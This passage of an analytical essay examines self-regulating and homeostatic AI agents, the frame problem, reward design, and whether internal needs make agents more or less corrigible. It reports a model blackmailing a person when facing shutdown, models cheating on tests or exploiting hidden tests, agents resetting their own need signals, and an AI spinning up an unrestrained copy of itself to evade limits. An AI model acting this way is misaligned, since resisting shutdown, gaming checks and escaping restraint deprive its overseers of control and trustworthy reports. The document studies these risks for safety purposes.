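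The designer chooses how many records the software waits for. If the software adds a record every 50 steps and waits for four, the agent may spend about 200 steps on a hopeless course before anything changes. If the software waits for only one, the agent may give up on a goal that was difficult but achievable.

Wang and colleagues trace the two loops to Ashby, but their slow loop can change the limits themselves, which the slow loop in his homeostat never did. A kitten built this way might respond to repeated burns by deciding that a higher skin temperature was acceptable. Sometimes a goal is wrong and should be revised, but an agent that has failed for 200 steps could also lower its standard because that is easier than succeeding. The coding agent, for example, could decide that the library's calls were never very important.

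They recognise this danger and require a research agent to justify a new question with evidence and get confirmation before adopting it. However, the agent that may have drifted also supplies the justification.

The monitors proposed for a research agent also conflict with each other. One flags search queries that differ too much from the original question. Another flags queries that are too similar to one another and prompts the agent to try new vocabulary and analogies from other fields. An agent studying how dust reduces solar power might respond by searching for how lotus leaves stay clean. That could be an excellent idea, but the first monitor would probably flag it as drift.

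The proposal comes without experiments, and Wang and colleagues write that the outer loop "remains largely unimplemented". BioBlue offers some indirect evidence about the inner loop. Its models stopped following their instructions even though the instructions stayed in context, which fits the idea that instructions can lose influence while still present. Adding a sentence about balance to the initial instructions improved performance, so a reminder might help, though one given at step 40 might work differently. Pihlakas suggests removing old reminders from the history, because otherwise a model that has gone wrong will see that it ignored several and may continue that pattern too.

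The proposal would be easy to test in BioBlue. One group of models could receive a reminder every 20 steps, another could receive an unrelated message of the same length, and a third could have its history cleared whenever a simple program detected runaway feeding. If clearing the history worked best, the problem would be what the models were copying from it, not that they had forgotten a goal.

### Regulators outside the model

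Some newer systems put part of the regulation into a separate component. *Multi²* (2026) divides an agent into a planner, which sets subgoals, and an executor, which carries them out. The paper reports better performance on several interactive benchmarks and less drift from the objective. These results support separating planning from action, but they do not test the two loops, one for keeping a goal and one for revising it. *Multi²* also trains its components with reinforcement learning, which may account for some of the improvement.

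*Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) regulates a language model with a separate program that never reads text. The program receives three numbers, for emotional intensity, valence (how positive or negative the tone is) and repetition, and returns an instruction about how the model should behave. It is meant to stop the model from escalating when a user provokes it, giving way to flattery, or repeating itself when it is stuck. This means a user can't override the program's rules with a written argument, although Sharma has not yet tested it against deliberate attacks. The study uses GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 both to produce the answers and to judge them, so the results depend on how well language models recognise these faults in one another.

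A controller of this kind could have caught GPT-4o mini's number series by detecting that the amount had gone up by five ten times in a row, without any information about potatoes. Wang and colleagues recommend such monitors as the easiest improvement to make, because they need only the log of past actions and no change to the model. But the controller measures only a fixed set of things that its designer chose, so in Sharma's system, an agent that drifted from its task calmly, politely and without repetition could escape notice.

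### Desperation as an internal state

Language models also have internal states that are not specified in a prompt. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and particular patterns in them correspond to concepts. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model runs. If this changes the model's behaviour, the pattern is one of the causes of that behaviour.

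*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), by Nicholas Sofroniew, Isaac Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, identifies patterns in a language model that correspond to emotions. According to the findings that Pihlakas and colleagues quote, a pattern for desperation helps cause a model facing shutdown to blackmail a person, and a model that repeatedly fails software tests to devise a way to cheat. Weakening the pattern for calm has a similar effect to strengthening the one for desperation.

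This resembles self-regulation more closely than anything in BioBlue, because the state is inside the model and changes what it does. It also fits one of the responses that Candia-Rivera allows for an agent in trouble, which is to try riskier options. Measured against his four requirements, however, it falls well short:

- **State estimation.** The pattern would have to track the model's own condition accurately. It might instead represent how desperate the situation in the text is, as it would for a character in a novel.
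- **Viability regulation.** Something would have to keep desperation within limits. In the software example, repeated failure leads to cheating, with no sign of a process that brings the model back to calm.
- **Uncertainty.** Desperation is not a calibrated estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong.
- **Goal adjustment.** The model does change its approach when this state changes, from solving the problem to passing the tests by other means. This arguably meets the requirement as written, and it is exactly what the designers didn't want.

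Researchers can supply the missing limits themselves. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu, Jack Gallagher and colleagues, identifies a direction in a model's activations that measures how close the model is to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Conversations about the model's own workings, or with emotionally vulnerable users, tend to move it away from that role. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Pihlakas and colleagues, keeping the activations within a fixed region along this direction stabilised the model's behaviour. The model's position along this direction is therefore an internal variable kept within limits, but the researchers, rather than the model, chose and enforced those limits.

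Pihlakas and Kuriakose wonder whether something like stress or boredom also explains the failures in BioBlue. They write that this hypothesis is confirmed by *StressPrompt*, which found that prompts designed to induce stress changed models' internal representations, and that models did best under moderate stress. This is at most indirect support, because *StressPrompt* put the stress into the prompt, whereas the hypothesis is that stress builds up over a long, repetitive task. Testing that would require measuring activations step by step. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Pihlakas suggests feeding the same histories to an open model and measuring its activations instead, assuming that the open and closed models represent the situation in similar ways.

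### What a number in a prompt lacks

BioBlue has no rule that ends a run early, and its quantities exist only as text, so a deviation from a target never interferes with the model's ability to read, reason or reply. GPT-4o mini could still answer as well as it had at the start when the quantity B was 10,978 units above its target of 100, whereas an animal would have died long before then.

If the language model controlling the survey robot doesn't keep the battery charged, the robot eventually stops, even if a faulty gauge reads 70 percent. But the model itself may run in a distant data centre and keep working after the battery runs out. Variables that affect the model's own functioning would include the space left in its context window, its remaining computation budget, and the condition of its stored notes.

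An experimenter could make a described quantity, B, affect the model's notes. For example, the software could delete a line of the notes for every ten units B was above its target. Overfeeding B would then damage the model's memory, but this alone wouldn't make the model regulate B. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn from the damage, and with fewer notes it might make more mistakes, feed B more and lose its notes faster.

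It would also need a mechanism that turns the damage into better behaviour. Training could provide one if the model practised under this rule until it learned to protect its notes. A controller like Ashby's could also provide one, by changing the model's instructions whenever the notes began to shrink and continuing to change them until the losses stopped. A number in a prompt has no such mechanism. It affects behaviour only while the model reads it correctly, and in the worst runs of BioBlue the model stopped doing so within ten steps.

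## Whether internal variables solve the frame problem or move it

Candia-Rivera holds that agents will remain exposed to the frame problem until internal regulation gives them a sense of what is significant. One reason to doubt this is that internal variables may show that something is wrong without showing which facts are relevant. Another is that if designers choose the variables, limits and weights, they may only have moved the preprogramming to another part of the agent.

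### Values as filters

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that values work as "relevance filters". On his account, an animal's vision picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the background, rather than giving the animal a neutral description of the scene to assess afterwards. An animal that first built a complete model of its surroundings, and then worked out what each part meant for it, would never finish. Heylighen draws on the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and his colleagues, who argue that any intelligence in the real world has to pick out what is relevant, whether or not it shares the limitations of animals.

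Heylighen explains the origin of these filters with Donald Campbell's idea of vicarious selectors, which stand in for natural selection. Natural selection kills animals that eat poison, but an animal that tastes a bitter berry can spit it out before it does harm. Some selectors anticipate others. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and the sight of a thorn bush lets it avoid the pain. Each of the many selectors responds to its own part of the situation, and Heylighen stresses that nothing adds up their results into one score. A homeostatic drive is a poor copy in this respect, since it reduces the agent's whole condition to a single number.

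He argues that agents need such filters because no computer could evaluate every possibility. With about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, chess has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

But these numbers measure the size of a search, whereas the frame problem is about relevance. Chess programs have no needs of their own, yet they beat the best human players while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. A program that writes 500 words one at a time, scoring 10,000 candidates for each, computes five million scores instead of 10²⁰⁰⁰. The large numbers show that an agent needs a filter, but not that the filter has to consist of needs.

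### Twenty facts about a dusty robot

Suppose the survey robot's battery charge is falling, and its log contains 20 true-or-false entries about the past month, such as whether a strong wind blew, whether the robot moved to a new valley and whether one of its wheels became stiff. Any of these might help explain the falling charge, alone or together with others, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Testing one a day would take about 2,870 years. The robot's drive depends only on how low the battery is, so it provides no basis for choosing among them.

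More internal variables would help the robot find the relevant facts if they measured different steps between the sun and the battery. Suppose a meter shows that the robot is using no more power than usual, and only eight of the 20 facts could affect how much power comes in. That leaves 255 combinations in which at least one of the eight matters. If only four of those eight changed in the week before charging slowed, 15 combinations remain. Animals benefit from a similar arrangement, since hunger and thirst prompt different searches and pain usually comes with a location.

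However, each of these reductions relied on the designers. They installed the meter, worked out which facts could affect the power supply, chose to look back a week, and wrote the list. The list doesn't include dust, so the most the robot can learn from it is that the wind had something to do with the problem.

A filter can also remove the best clue. Suppose the robot's photographs have been slightly hazy since the windstorm, because dust has settled on the lens as well. A robot that considers only its power supply when its battery is low will ignore the haze, because it concerns photography. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Fodor's view that analogy is the purest example of reasoning that can draw on anything, because it transfers information between areas "previously assumed to be irrelevant" to each other. The robot needs such an analogy to realise that the panels might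 be dusty too. The more strictly a low battery confines its attention to power, the less likely the robot is to make one.

### What learning, knowledge and a body add

If charging had slowed after each of ten windstorms, the robot could learn from its log to connect the wind with the slow charging. After a single windstorm, it has no more reason to attribute the slow charging to the wind than to the move to a new valley in the same week. A robot that relies on learning alone needs the problem to recur, and it may not survive many recurrences.

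With a world model, meaning knowledge of how things affect one another, the robot might need only one windstorm to work out what is wrong. If the model includes the facts that wind carries dust and that dust settles on surfaces and blocks light, the robot can explain both the hazy photographs and the slow charging. It could then check this explanation by photographing its panels. The low battery gives it a reason to look for a cause, but it needs the model to find one. The frame problem reappears within the model, because the robot has to pick out these facts from everything else it knows about wind.

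With a suitable body, the robot may not need to find the cause. If it can only tilt or shake its panels, it can try both in an afternoon without knowing why charging has slowed. This works only if one of those actions removes dust.

Here is how each of these does on the three parts of the test:

| | Noticing | Finding | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | Yes, once the charge falls | No | Low, and it gives the robot a deadline |
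| Meters along the power supply | Yes, and sooner | Partly | Low, once installed |
| Learning from the log | Yes, if it tracks charging | Yes, if the problem recurs often enough | Possibly months |
| World model | Yes, when a prediction fails | Yes, if it covers dust and the robot retrieves the right facts | Quick to use, but slow to train |
| Body with few actions | No | No, but trial and error may replace it | Low, if one of the actions works |

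The deadline is a benefit. If the robot has 33 percent charge and loses 4 percentage points a day, it will reach its viability limit of 5 percent in a week. It could consider possible causes for five days and then act on the most likely one. This is a partial answer to Fodor's question of when to stop thinking, and it might have got R2D1 into the room before the bomb went off. But a deadline doesn't make the robot more likely to have considered the right cause by then.

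### Filters learned from human writing

Heylighen argues that large language models have "side-stepped" the frame problem without needing a body or needs of their own, because they learn from human writing, which already reflects what people consider relevant. A model's attention mechanism gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most for predicting the next one. When someone asks why a solar panel is charging slowly, the model can produce plausible causes without considering every possible sentence. Yet Heylighen calls these models "allotelic", meaning that any goals they form serve a goal that someone else gave them.

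If Heylighen is right, relevance doesn't depend on self-regulation, and Candia-Rivera's claim is wrong as it stands. But Heylighen reports no experiment to test his explanation of how the models work, and he uses the word "values" very broadly. The fact that dust blocks light, for example, is not a value. To predict text about solar panels, a model has to learn both what people care about and how the world works, and it uses its knowledge of how the world works to connect the wind with the panels.

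Filters learned from text are most dependable in situations similar to those people have written about, so they may be less dependable in novel ones. They can also select facts that are relevant to the wrong aim. When GPT-5.6 Sol exploited hidden tests, it had found information that was relevant to its score but not to the work its users wanted.

### Three meanings of "external"

The objection about origin applies to Candia-Rivera's homeostatic cost. For five internal variables, a designer outside the agent has to choose ten limits, five weights, the parameter λ and the shape of the penalty. Yet Candia-Rivera writes that internal variables influence behaviour in ways that "cannot be reduced to externally defined objectives".

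Still, this is much less than exhaustive preprogramming. The designers don't have to list everything that could drain the battery, and the agent can use the limits on its charge to detect a drain caused by dust even though nobody thought of dust. Internal variables greatly reduce the preprogramming needed to notice problems but hardly reduce what is needed to find their causes.

Whether the agent's objective is still external depends on which of three things "external" means:

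- **Authorship.** Who or what wrote the standard?
- **Location.** Where does the signal that measures success arise?
- **Revisability.** Can the agent change the standard?

| Agent | Authorship | Location | Revisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot scored on photographs | Designers | Training software | None |
| Robot with a battery drive | Designers | Inside the robot | None |
| Simulated agent with a movable energy set point | Its programmer | Inside the agent | One set point, by a fixed rule |
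| Bacterium looking for food | Natural selection | Inside the cell | Very little |
| Person on a diet | Natural selection, upbringing and the person | Brain and body | Some |

Replacing the photography score with a battery drive changes only the location, which is the least important of the three. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, whether it eats because it is hungry or plays with a puzzle for its own sake. Both activities also depend on something outside the animal, the food or the puzzle.

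### The enactive reply

Enactivists consider it essential that an agent itself determines what matters to it. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) treat the frame problem and several other classic objections to AI as versions of one difficulty, which is how to design a system for which relevant features of the world are significant from its own perspective and not only from the designer's. They argue that giving a program a robot body is not enough, and that the system also needs constitutive autonomy and adaptivity.

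In an autonomous system, as Kiverstein and colleagues explain it, each process enables at least one other, relies on at least one other, and would break down without this support. In a cell, for example, metabolism makes the materials for the membrane, and the membrane maintains the conditions that metabolism needs. The survey robot lacks this mutual dependence. Its battery, panels and motors don't make one another. If it runs out of power, its parts remain, and it may work again once someone cleans the panels.

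In Di Paolo's definition, an adaptive system that is close to a viability limit can distinguish changes that bring it closer to the limit from changes that take it further away, and it reverses the dangerous ones in time. Suppose the survey robot has 12 percent charge and a limit of 5 percent. If its charge is rising, it can carry on. If it is losing 2 percentage points an hour, it has three and a half hours to reverse the trend. An engineer could easily make the robot respond to the rate of change as well as the level. But the robot also needs an action that will reverse the trend under the dust, and the definition doesn't explain how to find one.

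The argument from autonomy to relevance is that a living thing must keep producing itself, so it already has a stake in what helps or harms it. Kiverstein and colleagues conclude that a living thing does not have to work out what is relevant from everything it knows, because relevance is "intrinsic to what is perceived".

This is a plausible account of why anything matters to an organism, but a less convincing one of how an organism finds out what matters in a new environment. Heylighen mentions that an animal may eat a sweet but poisonous fruit. Such an animal is fully autonomous in the enactivist sense, and the poison directly threatens its survival, but the animal perceives the fruit as food.

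If the enactive reply is right, an autonomous agent could revise the standard it uses to judge its goals, because its history can change what it needs and values. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that it has proven difficult to build artificial agents that physically produce themselves, which is why Di Paolo proposed robots with self-sustaining patterns of behaviour instead.

Froese and Ziemke mainly want to build better models of natural minds, so they also allow that the lack of real agency may not matter for engineering. Their argument is compatible with a robot that cleans the dust off its panels without having a perspective of its own.

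### Jaeger's argument about algorithms

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes a stronger claim about what machines can do. He argues that algorithms cannot set their own intrinsic goals:

1. An organism's most basic goal is to stay alive. It has this goal because it continually makes its own parts, and nobody assigned it.
2. People supply an algorithm's instructions, data, target function and computer. Someone can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance, so it doesn't have to do anything to continue existing.
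3. In a cell, genes help make the machinery that reads them. Software doesn't make its own hardware, and even a robot's software affects the world only through sensors and motors that someone else provided.
4. An algorithm therefore exists in a "small world", where each problem has a defined starting point, target and set of possible steps. An organism lives in a "large world", where it first has to turn an ambiguous situation into a problem it can solve.
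5. An algorithm can't do this in general. To limit its search, it has to identify what is relevant, but that requires another search, which also needs limits.

Jaeger concludes that making current AI systems larger will never give them goals of their own. He is right that people supply an algorithm's target function, at least at the start. His argument is weakest where he infers what the algorithm can do from who supplied that function. He grants that programs can imitate self-producing systems, including programs that change their own rules. He replies that any such simulation must be incomplete, but he cites the mathematical arguments for this without setting them out.

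Organisms would also get stuck in the regress about relevance if they had no way to stop it. Jaeger says even the simplest organism can deal with it, and gives the example of a bacterium that has evolved to distinguish nutrients from toxins. But the bacterium's ancestors adapted to those chemicals over many generations. Like the cricket's wiring, this adaptation solves the problem within a familiar context. It doesn't show that a bacterium can work out what is relevant in a context its ancestors never encountered.

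Jaeger also argues that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity or create new representations of what they know. GPT-6 Astra made up its own notation for unfamiliar games, which is at least an apparent counterexample. Jaeger could reply, correctly, that the games are small worlds. The example affects his claim about intrinsic goals less, because Astra's aim of winning came from its prompt.

According to Jaeger, the problem of relevance does not exist for an algorithm, because its small world has only one frame of reference. This makes no practical difference to the survey robot, which stops when dust blocks the light even if its program has no representation of dust.

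### The functionalist reply

A functionalist holds that what matters about a state is what it does, wherever it came from. Two survey robots could be identical in every respect, including a set point of 70 percent charge, even if an engineer chose the set point for one and an evolutionary algorithm produced it for the other. They would behave the same way in the same dust. The origin of a set point alone therefore can't explain why one agent copes with a novel context and another fails. Animals also regulate their body temperature without having chosen what it should be.

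Singh and colleagues observe that the source and meaning of rewards make no difference to the theory or algorithms of reinforcement learning. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis place intrinsic and extrinsic reward signals on a continuum rather than strictly dividing them.

This is a good answer to the claim that an agent must create a set point itself for it to be useful. But it shows only that the set point's origin doesn't matter if the regulation works, and it is still in doubt whether regulation works in novel contexts.

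Where a set point came from can also be evidence of how good it is. A set point that an engineer guessed may never have been tested, whereas natural selection has tested an animal's set points over many generations, though only in the conditions where its ancestors lived.

The functionalist reply supports reprioritising, because a drive that designers wrote can change which goal comes first. It also supports forming new subgoals, if the agent can learn them. It neither shows nor rules out that an agent can revise its standard. A functionalist should care whether an agent can do this, because an agent that can change its set point may behave differently from one that can't.

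### Rewards that come from a search

On an evolutionary view, a search can find the agent's internal standard, so designers don't have to write it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto note that reinforcement learning leaves the source of rewards unspecified, and they propose a framework that places rewards in an evolutionary context.

Part of the case against giving an agent only homeostatic drives comes from animal psychology. Clark Hull's drive theory traced all motivation to bodily needs, or to things an animal had learned to associate with meeting them. But under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore than eat, and rats would cross electrified grids to reach new spaces. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Exploration also stayed rewarding without repeated pairing with food, whereas a learned association fades. Singh and colleagues infer that evolution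 made exploration rewarding in itself because it helped animals survive and reproduce.

Their 2010 paper defines the best reward function for an agent as

*r** = arg maxᵣ E[F(*h*)]

The agent spends a lifetime learning to collect the reward *r* in a randomly drawn environment. Its history over that lifetime is *h*, and F(*h*) is its fitness by a measure the designer chose. The agent searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, while an outer search looks for the reward function that leads to the highest average fitness.

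The candidate reward functions include the designer's own measure used directly as a reward, so the best candidate does at least as well as that one. An agent that could work out the best plan for its whole life would gain nothing from a different reward. But an agent that has to learn by trial and error might do better if it is also rewarded for behaviour that only helps later.

The researchers tested this in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four areas by barriers with gaps. Two of the four corners held boxes, so there were six possible layouts. The agent could move, open a box or eat. Food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. An open box had a 10 percent chance of closing at each step, and once closed it contained food again. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

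In one version, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The researchers compared 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the boxes, but not on where the agent was. For the version with a delay, these were the best reward function overall and the best one that depended only on eating:

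| Situation | Best overall | Best based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With the best overall reward, a hungry agent normally lost 0.05 per step but only 0.01 when it had just opened a box. It therefore had a reason to open boxes even while they were empty, and it had learned the way to them by the time food appeared. The reward based only on eating was −0.01 at every step of the first half, whatever the agent did.

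In both versions, the best overall reward led to more eating than the best reward based only on eating. It made the agent run back and forth between the boxes, which was usually more efficient than waiting an average of ten steps for one box to close. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside a single box. Some reward functions encouraged opening boxes so strongly that their agents kept both boxes open for longer but didn't take the time to eat.

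The experiment is good evidence that a designer's measure of success isn't always the best reward for an agent with limited time to learn. The reward for opening boxes works like one of Campbell's vicarious selectors, because it favours useful behaviour before the benefit arrives.

However, it still requires preprogramming. The researchers chose the measure of fitness, the six layouts and the features that a reward could depend on. They also tested 54,000 reward functions on 200 lifetimes of 20,000 steps each, a total of 216 billion steps, so a similar search for the survey robot would have to take place in simulation. If the simulated deserts had no dust, nothing in the search would favour a reward that helps with dust.

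The search might still find a reward that helps indirectly. If the simulated deserts included shade, frost and damaged panels, the search might favour a reward for trying new ways of parking whenever charging slowed. A robot with this reward could recover from dust even if no designer had thought of dust. This seems the most promising way to prepare an internal standard for new contexts, but the experiment with the boxes didn't test it, because the search covered all six layouts.

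The evolutionary reply most clearly supports the claim that an agent can learn new subgoals during its life, such as reaching a particular box. The outer search also revises the standard, but it does this between lifetimes and the agent has no part in it.

### Whether any system revises its own standard

Some existing agents change a set point, a learning rate or their priorities, but each relies on a standard it can't change. In the simulation of social allostasis, that standard is the equation that moves the energy set point. In *Need is All You Need* it is the accuracy test, and in MAGELLAN it is the definition of success. Wang and colleagues' loop for reformulating goals is still mostly a proposal.

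This is difficult because any agent that changes a standard for a reason needs some way to judge that the new standard is better. If it can also revise how it judges, it needs another way to judge that revision. Eventually it either relies on something it doesn't revise or makes an arbitrary change.

Heylighen's account of values suggests how to make this less restrictive. In people, many partly independent values compete, and none always determines what a person does. A hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers that they wanted to lose weight. A person can use some values to question another, and later question those values too.

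The survey robot could have a simple version of this, with a set point for its battery, a target for its photographs and a limit on how uncertain it may be about its condition. If it kept failing to meet all three at once, it could relax one to protect the others. Its designers would still have written the rules for relaxing them, but none of the targets would be permanent.

To tell whether the robot was revising a standard, researchers would need to give it a standard that was wrong in a way its designers had not anticipated. For example, its battery might age so that charging above 50 percent gradually damaged it, while the set point stayed at 70 percent. The drive would keep rewarding the robot for charging to 70 percent as the battery got worse. To fix this, the robot would have to discover that its own set point was among the relevant facts.

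## Self-regulating agents and human control

If the survey robot's set point of 70 percent is damaging its battery, an engineer could lower the set point to 50 percent, but this works only if the robot accepts the change. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction from people, including being shut down. Internal needs might make an agent more corrigible, because it can stop acting once they are satisfied. But an agent that protects its own condition may also have a reason to resist human interference.

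### Needs that can be satisfied

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, because it never has enough.

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that homeostatic goals keep an agent from pursuing an objective without limit. In living things, too much of something good is as harmful as too little, so each need has a range that counts as enough. An agent built this way and asked for 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then stop. It could still do harm, but he expects less harm than from an agent that never stops.

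Several needs can also keep one another in check. If the survey robot treats a target of 40 photographs a day as one of its needs, its squared drive gives it a reason to charge first whenever its battery is the more neglected need. Simply adding up the shortfalls would not give it that reason. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a weighted sum of objectives as the traditional approach in machine learning, and calls balancing objectives a basic competency for all animals and one of the hardest things for AI.

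These checks depend on the robot being able to meet its needs. If dust keeps the battery low, charging is always the most urgent need, so the robot stops taking photographs and keeps trying in vain to recharge. Pihlakas says that an agent must sometimes abandon an impossible goal so that it doesn't sacrifice everything else.

Agents with bounded goals can still overshoot them. The language models in BioBlue, for example, pushed some quantities far past their targets. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents a set of small simulated worlds for testing whether agents can keep such goals in balance.

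*Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (Muraven, 2017) proposes giving artificial agents a form of human "goal fatigue". Muraven argues that people rarely pursue one goal to the exclusion of all others, because they have several basic goals, such as survival, competence and social connection, that often conflict. Pursuing one means suppressing the others, which gets harder over time, so people eventually switch goals even when the first is going well. They take breaks from work, video games and even heroin. An engineer could build goal fatigue into an agent even if the theory did not hold for people.

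However, fatigue would also weaken restraint, and a tired agent may abandon the goal of avoiding harm if it has one. Muraven wants agents to hold more firmly to goals higher in their hierarchy, but this would protect a badly written top-level goal as well as a good one. His claim that conflict between goals will correct a misspecified one in the long run is too optimistic, since the survey robot could balance its battery, motors and photographs perfectly and still crush the fossils.

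The comparison with people also understates the risk from self-regulating agents, because most people have little power, need sleep and live among others who can stop them. Muraven himself mentions a dictator who convinces himself that jailing his opponents is good for society.

### How much certainty is enough

A bounded need can still lead to unbounded effort if the agent maximizes its chance of meeting that need. Suppose the survey robot scores 1 if its charge stays within limits all year, and 0 otherwise. With one battery, its chance of success is 90 percent. Each spare battery takes over if all the earlier ones fail, and also has a 10 percent chance of failing.

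| Batteries | Chance of staying within limits | Gain from the last battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | – |
| 2 | 99% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.009 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.00009 |

The robot never needs a charge above its limits, yet every spare battery raises its expected score. If there is no penalty for collecting spares, it will keep collecting them. If each spare deducts 0.005 points from its score, it stops at three batteries because of that penalty, and the limits on its charge play no part.

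In Pihlakas's design, the agent's other needs discourage it from pursuing any one need too far, since collecting batteries heats the motors and takes time away from photography. A commenter on his post argues that an agent could get around this kind of restraint by delegating. In the commenter's example, an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but finds all effort mildly unpleasant, so it doesn't build a fortress to protect them. But it can rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness, and the copy will build the fortress. According to the commenter, having several needs doesn't prevent this, because the AI can meet its other needs while the copy builds.

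Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, but replies that homeostasis is necessary, not sufficient, for a safe agent. He argues that making the copy has a downside for the original agent, which is responsible for what the copy does and should consider any damage to its own other needs. This answer works only if the damage affects a need the agent has.

He also concedes that building guarantees against future risks can be an unbounded goal, and he relies on diminishing returns to limit it. In the table, the returns shrink tenfold with each battery but never reach zero, so the robot will stop adding batteries only if there is a drawback that outweighs them.

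Another remedy is to build a satisficer, an agent that can stop when it is sure enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten, it has met its target, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it doesn't keep recounting them. With a threshold of 99 percent, the survey robot would stop at two batteries.

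But the paperclip target applies to an average. A commenter on that post points out that a satisficer of this kind would also accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since that averages ten. Counting at most nine paperclips in any outcome rules out this gamble, but the agent is then maximising a bounded quantity, and one more recount always raises its average a little. A satisficer's rule also doesn't stop it from handing the job to a maximiser, which would meet the target too.

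The certainty objection applies to agents that plan ahead, not to Ashby's homeostat, which would never stockpile anything. An allostatic agent can nearly always find another threat to reduce, so the foresight that keeps the survey robot from running out of power at night also weakens the argument that its needs are safely bounded.

### Reasons to resist a shutdown

Even an agent with no internal needs may have a reason to stay switched on. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, credits Omohundro (2008) and others with the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that agents with very different final goals may pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Avoiding shutdown is probably another such intermediate goal, since a robot whose final goal is to take photographs can't do so when it is off.

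A robot scored on photographs loses its reason to resist shutdown when the survey is finished, or when a better robot is ready to take over and the score counts photographs from either robot. A robot whose goal is its own viability would seem to keep that reason in both cases.

Whether it does depends on its reward. Suppose that if the survey robot stays on, its drive will be 0.05 at every later step, and that the discount factor is 0.9. If an engineer switches it off, it earns nothing more. Here is the total reward it can expect from staying on:

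| Reward at each step | Drive now 0 | Drive now 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| The fall in its drive | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Minus its drive | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 point if every variable is within limits | 10 | 10 |

If the robot is rewarded for reducing its drive, it has a reason to resist being switched off only while it has a need to correct. Once its needs are met, it does slightly better switched off, because its drive can only rise. If it is penalized for its drive instead, it always does better switched off. Only the reward for staying within limits gives it a permanent reason to resist.

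Self-regulation doesn't automatically make an agent resist shutdown. But a robot that does better when switched off may let its battery die, which few designers would want. The obvious fix is to reward the robot for staying in operation, but this also gives it a reason to resist an engineer who tries to switch it off. Designers could instead penalise breakdowns but not deliberate shutdowns, though a robot that benefits from a shutdown might then try to provoke one.

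A similar difficulty arises when the engineer changes a set point. Pihlakas expects a homeostatic agent to allow this, because it assumes that its set points may change and has little to lose once its needs are met. Suppose the engineer wants to lower the robot's battery set point from 70 to 50 percent. If the robot judges the future by its present set point, it predicts a deviation of 0.2, which adds 0.04 to its drive for as long as the change lasts and gives it a small reason to prevent the change. If it judges the future by whatever set point it will have at the time, it no longer has this reason, but it may gain from talking the engineer into a set point that is easy to maintain. Pihlakas wants agents neither to resist such changes nor to induce them, and writes that the details still need to be worked out and tested.

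Heylighen regards self-preservation as dangerous in AI. He argues that fears of an AI takeover assume motives for survival and dominance that language models lack. If he is right, giving these models viability limits to defend would add a survival motive and make them less safe.

He also rejects instrumental convergence, arguing that no computer could calculate a realistic measure of everything an agent values. This is less convincing, because an agent doesn't need a complete measure of value to work out that it can't finish a task if it is shut down. In one experiment, a language model facing shutdown resorted to blackmail.

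### A need the agent can reset

Candia-Rivera lists three ways internal regulation could go wrong. In one, the internal signals become targets, and the agent improves its readings at the expense of its task or its user's wellbeing. For example, the survey robot might recalibrate its battery gauge because that is easier than charging the battery.

A homeostatic reward might limit this danger, because an agent can't earn more relief than the need it started with. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in a simulated world where an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent earned a reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three needs by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the total drive started at 0.75. In some versions, the agent could also reset all three needs to zero with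 a single action.

Relief can therefore earn the agent at most 0.75 in one episode, even with the reset, and solving the task pays better. On all 200 sampled layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 in total by using the reset once or twice and still reaching the goal. But the agents hardly ever learned to do this:

- Without the reset, they learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs. With it, they learned it in 2 of 80.
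- In a second task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of 20 with it.

In one set-up, agents rewarded only for the task succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but also adding the reset, which let the agent satisfy its needs directly, lowered it to 1.

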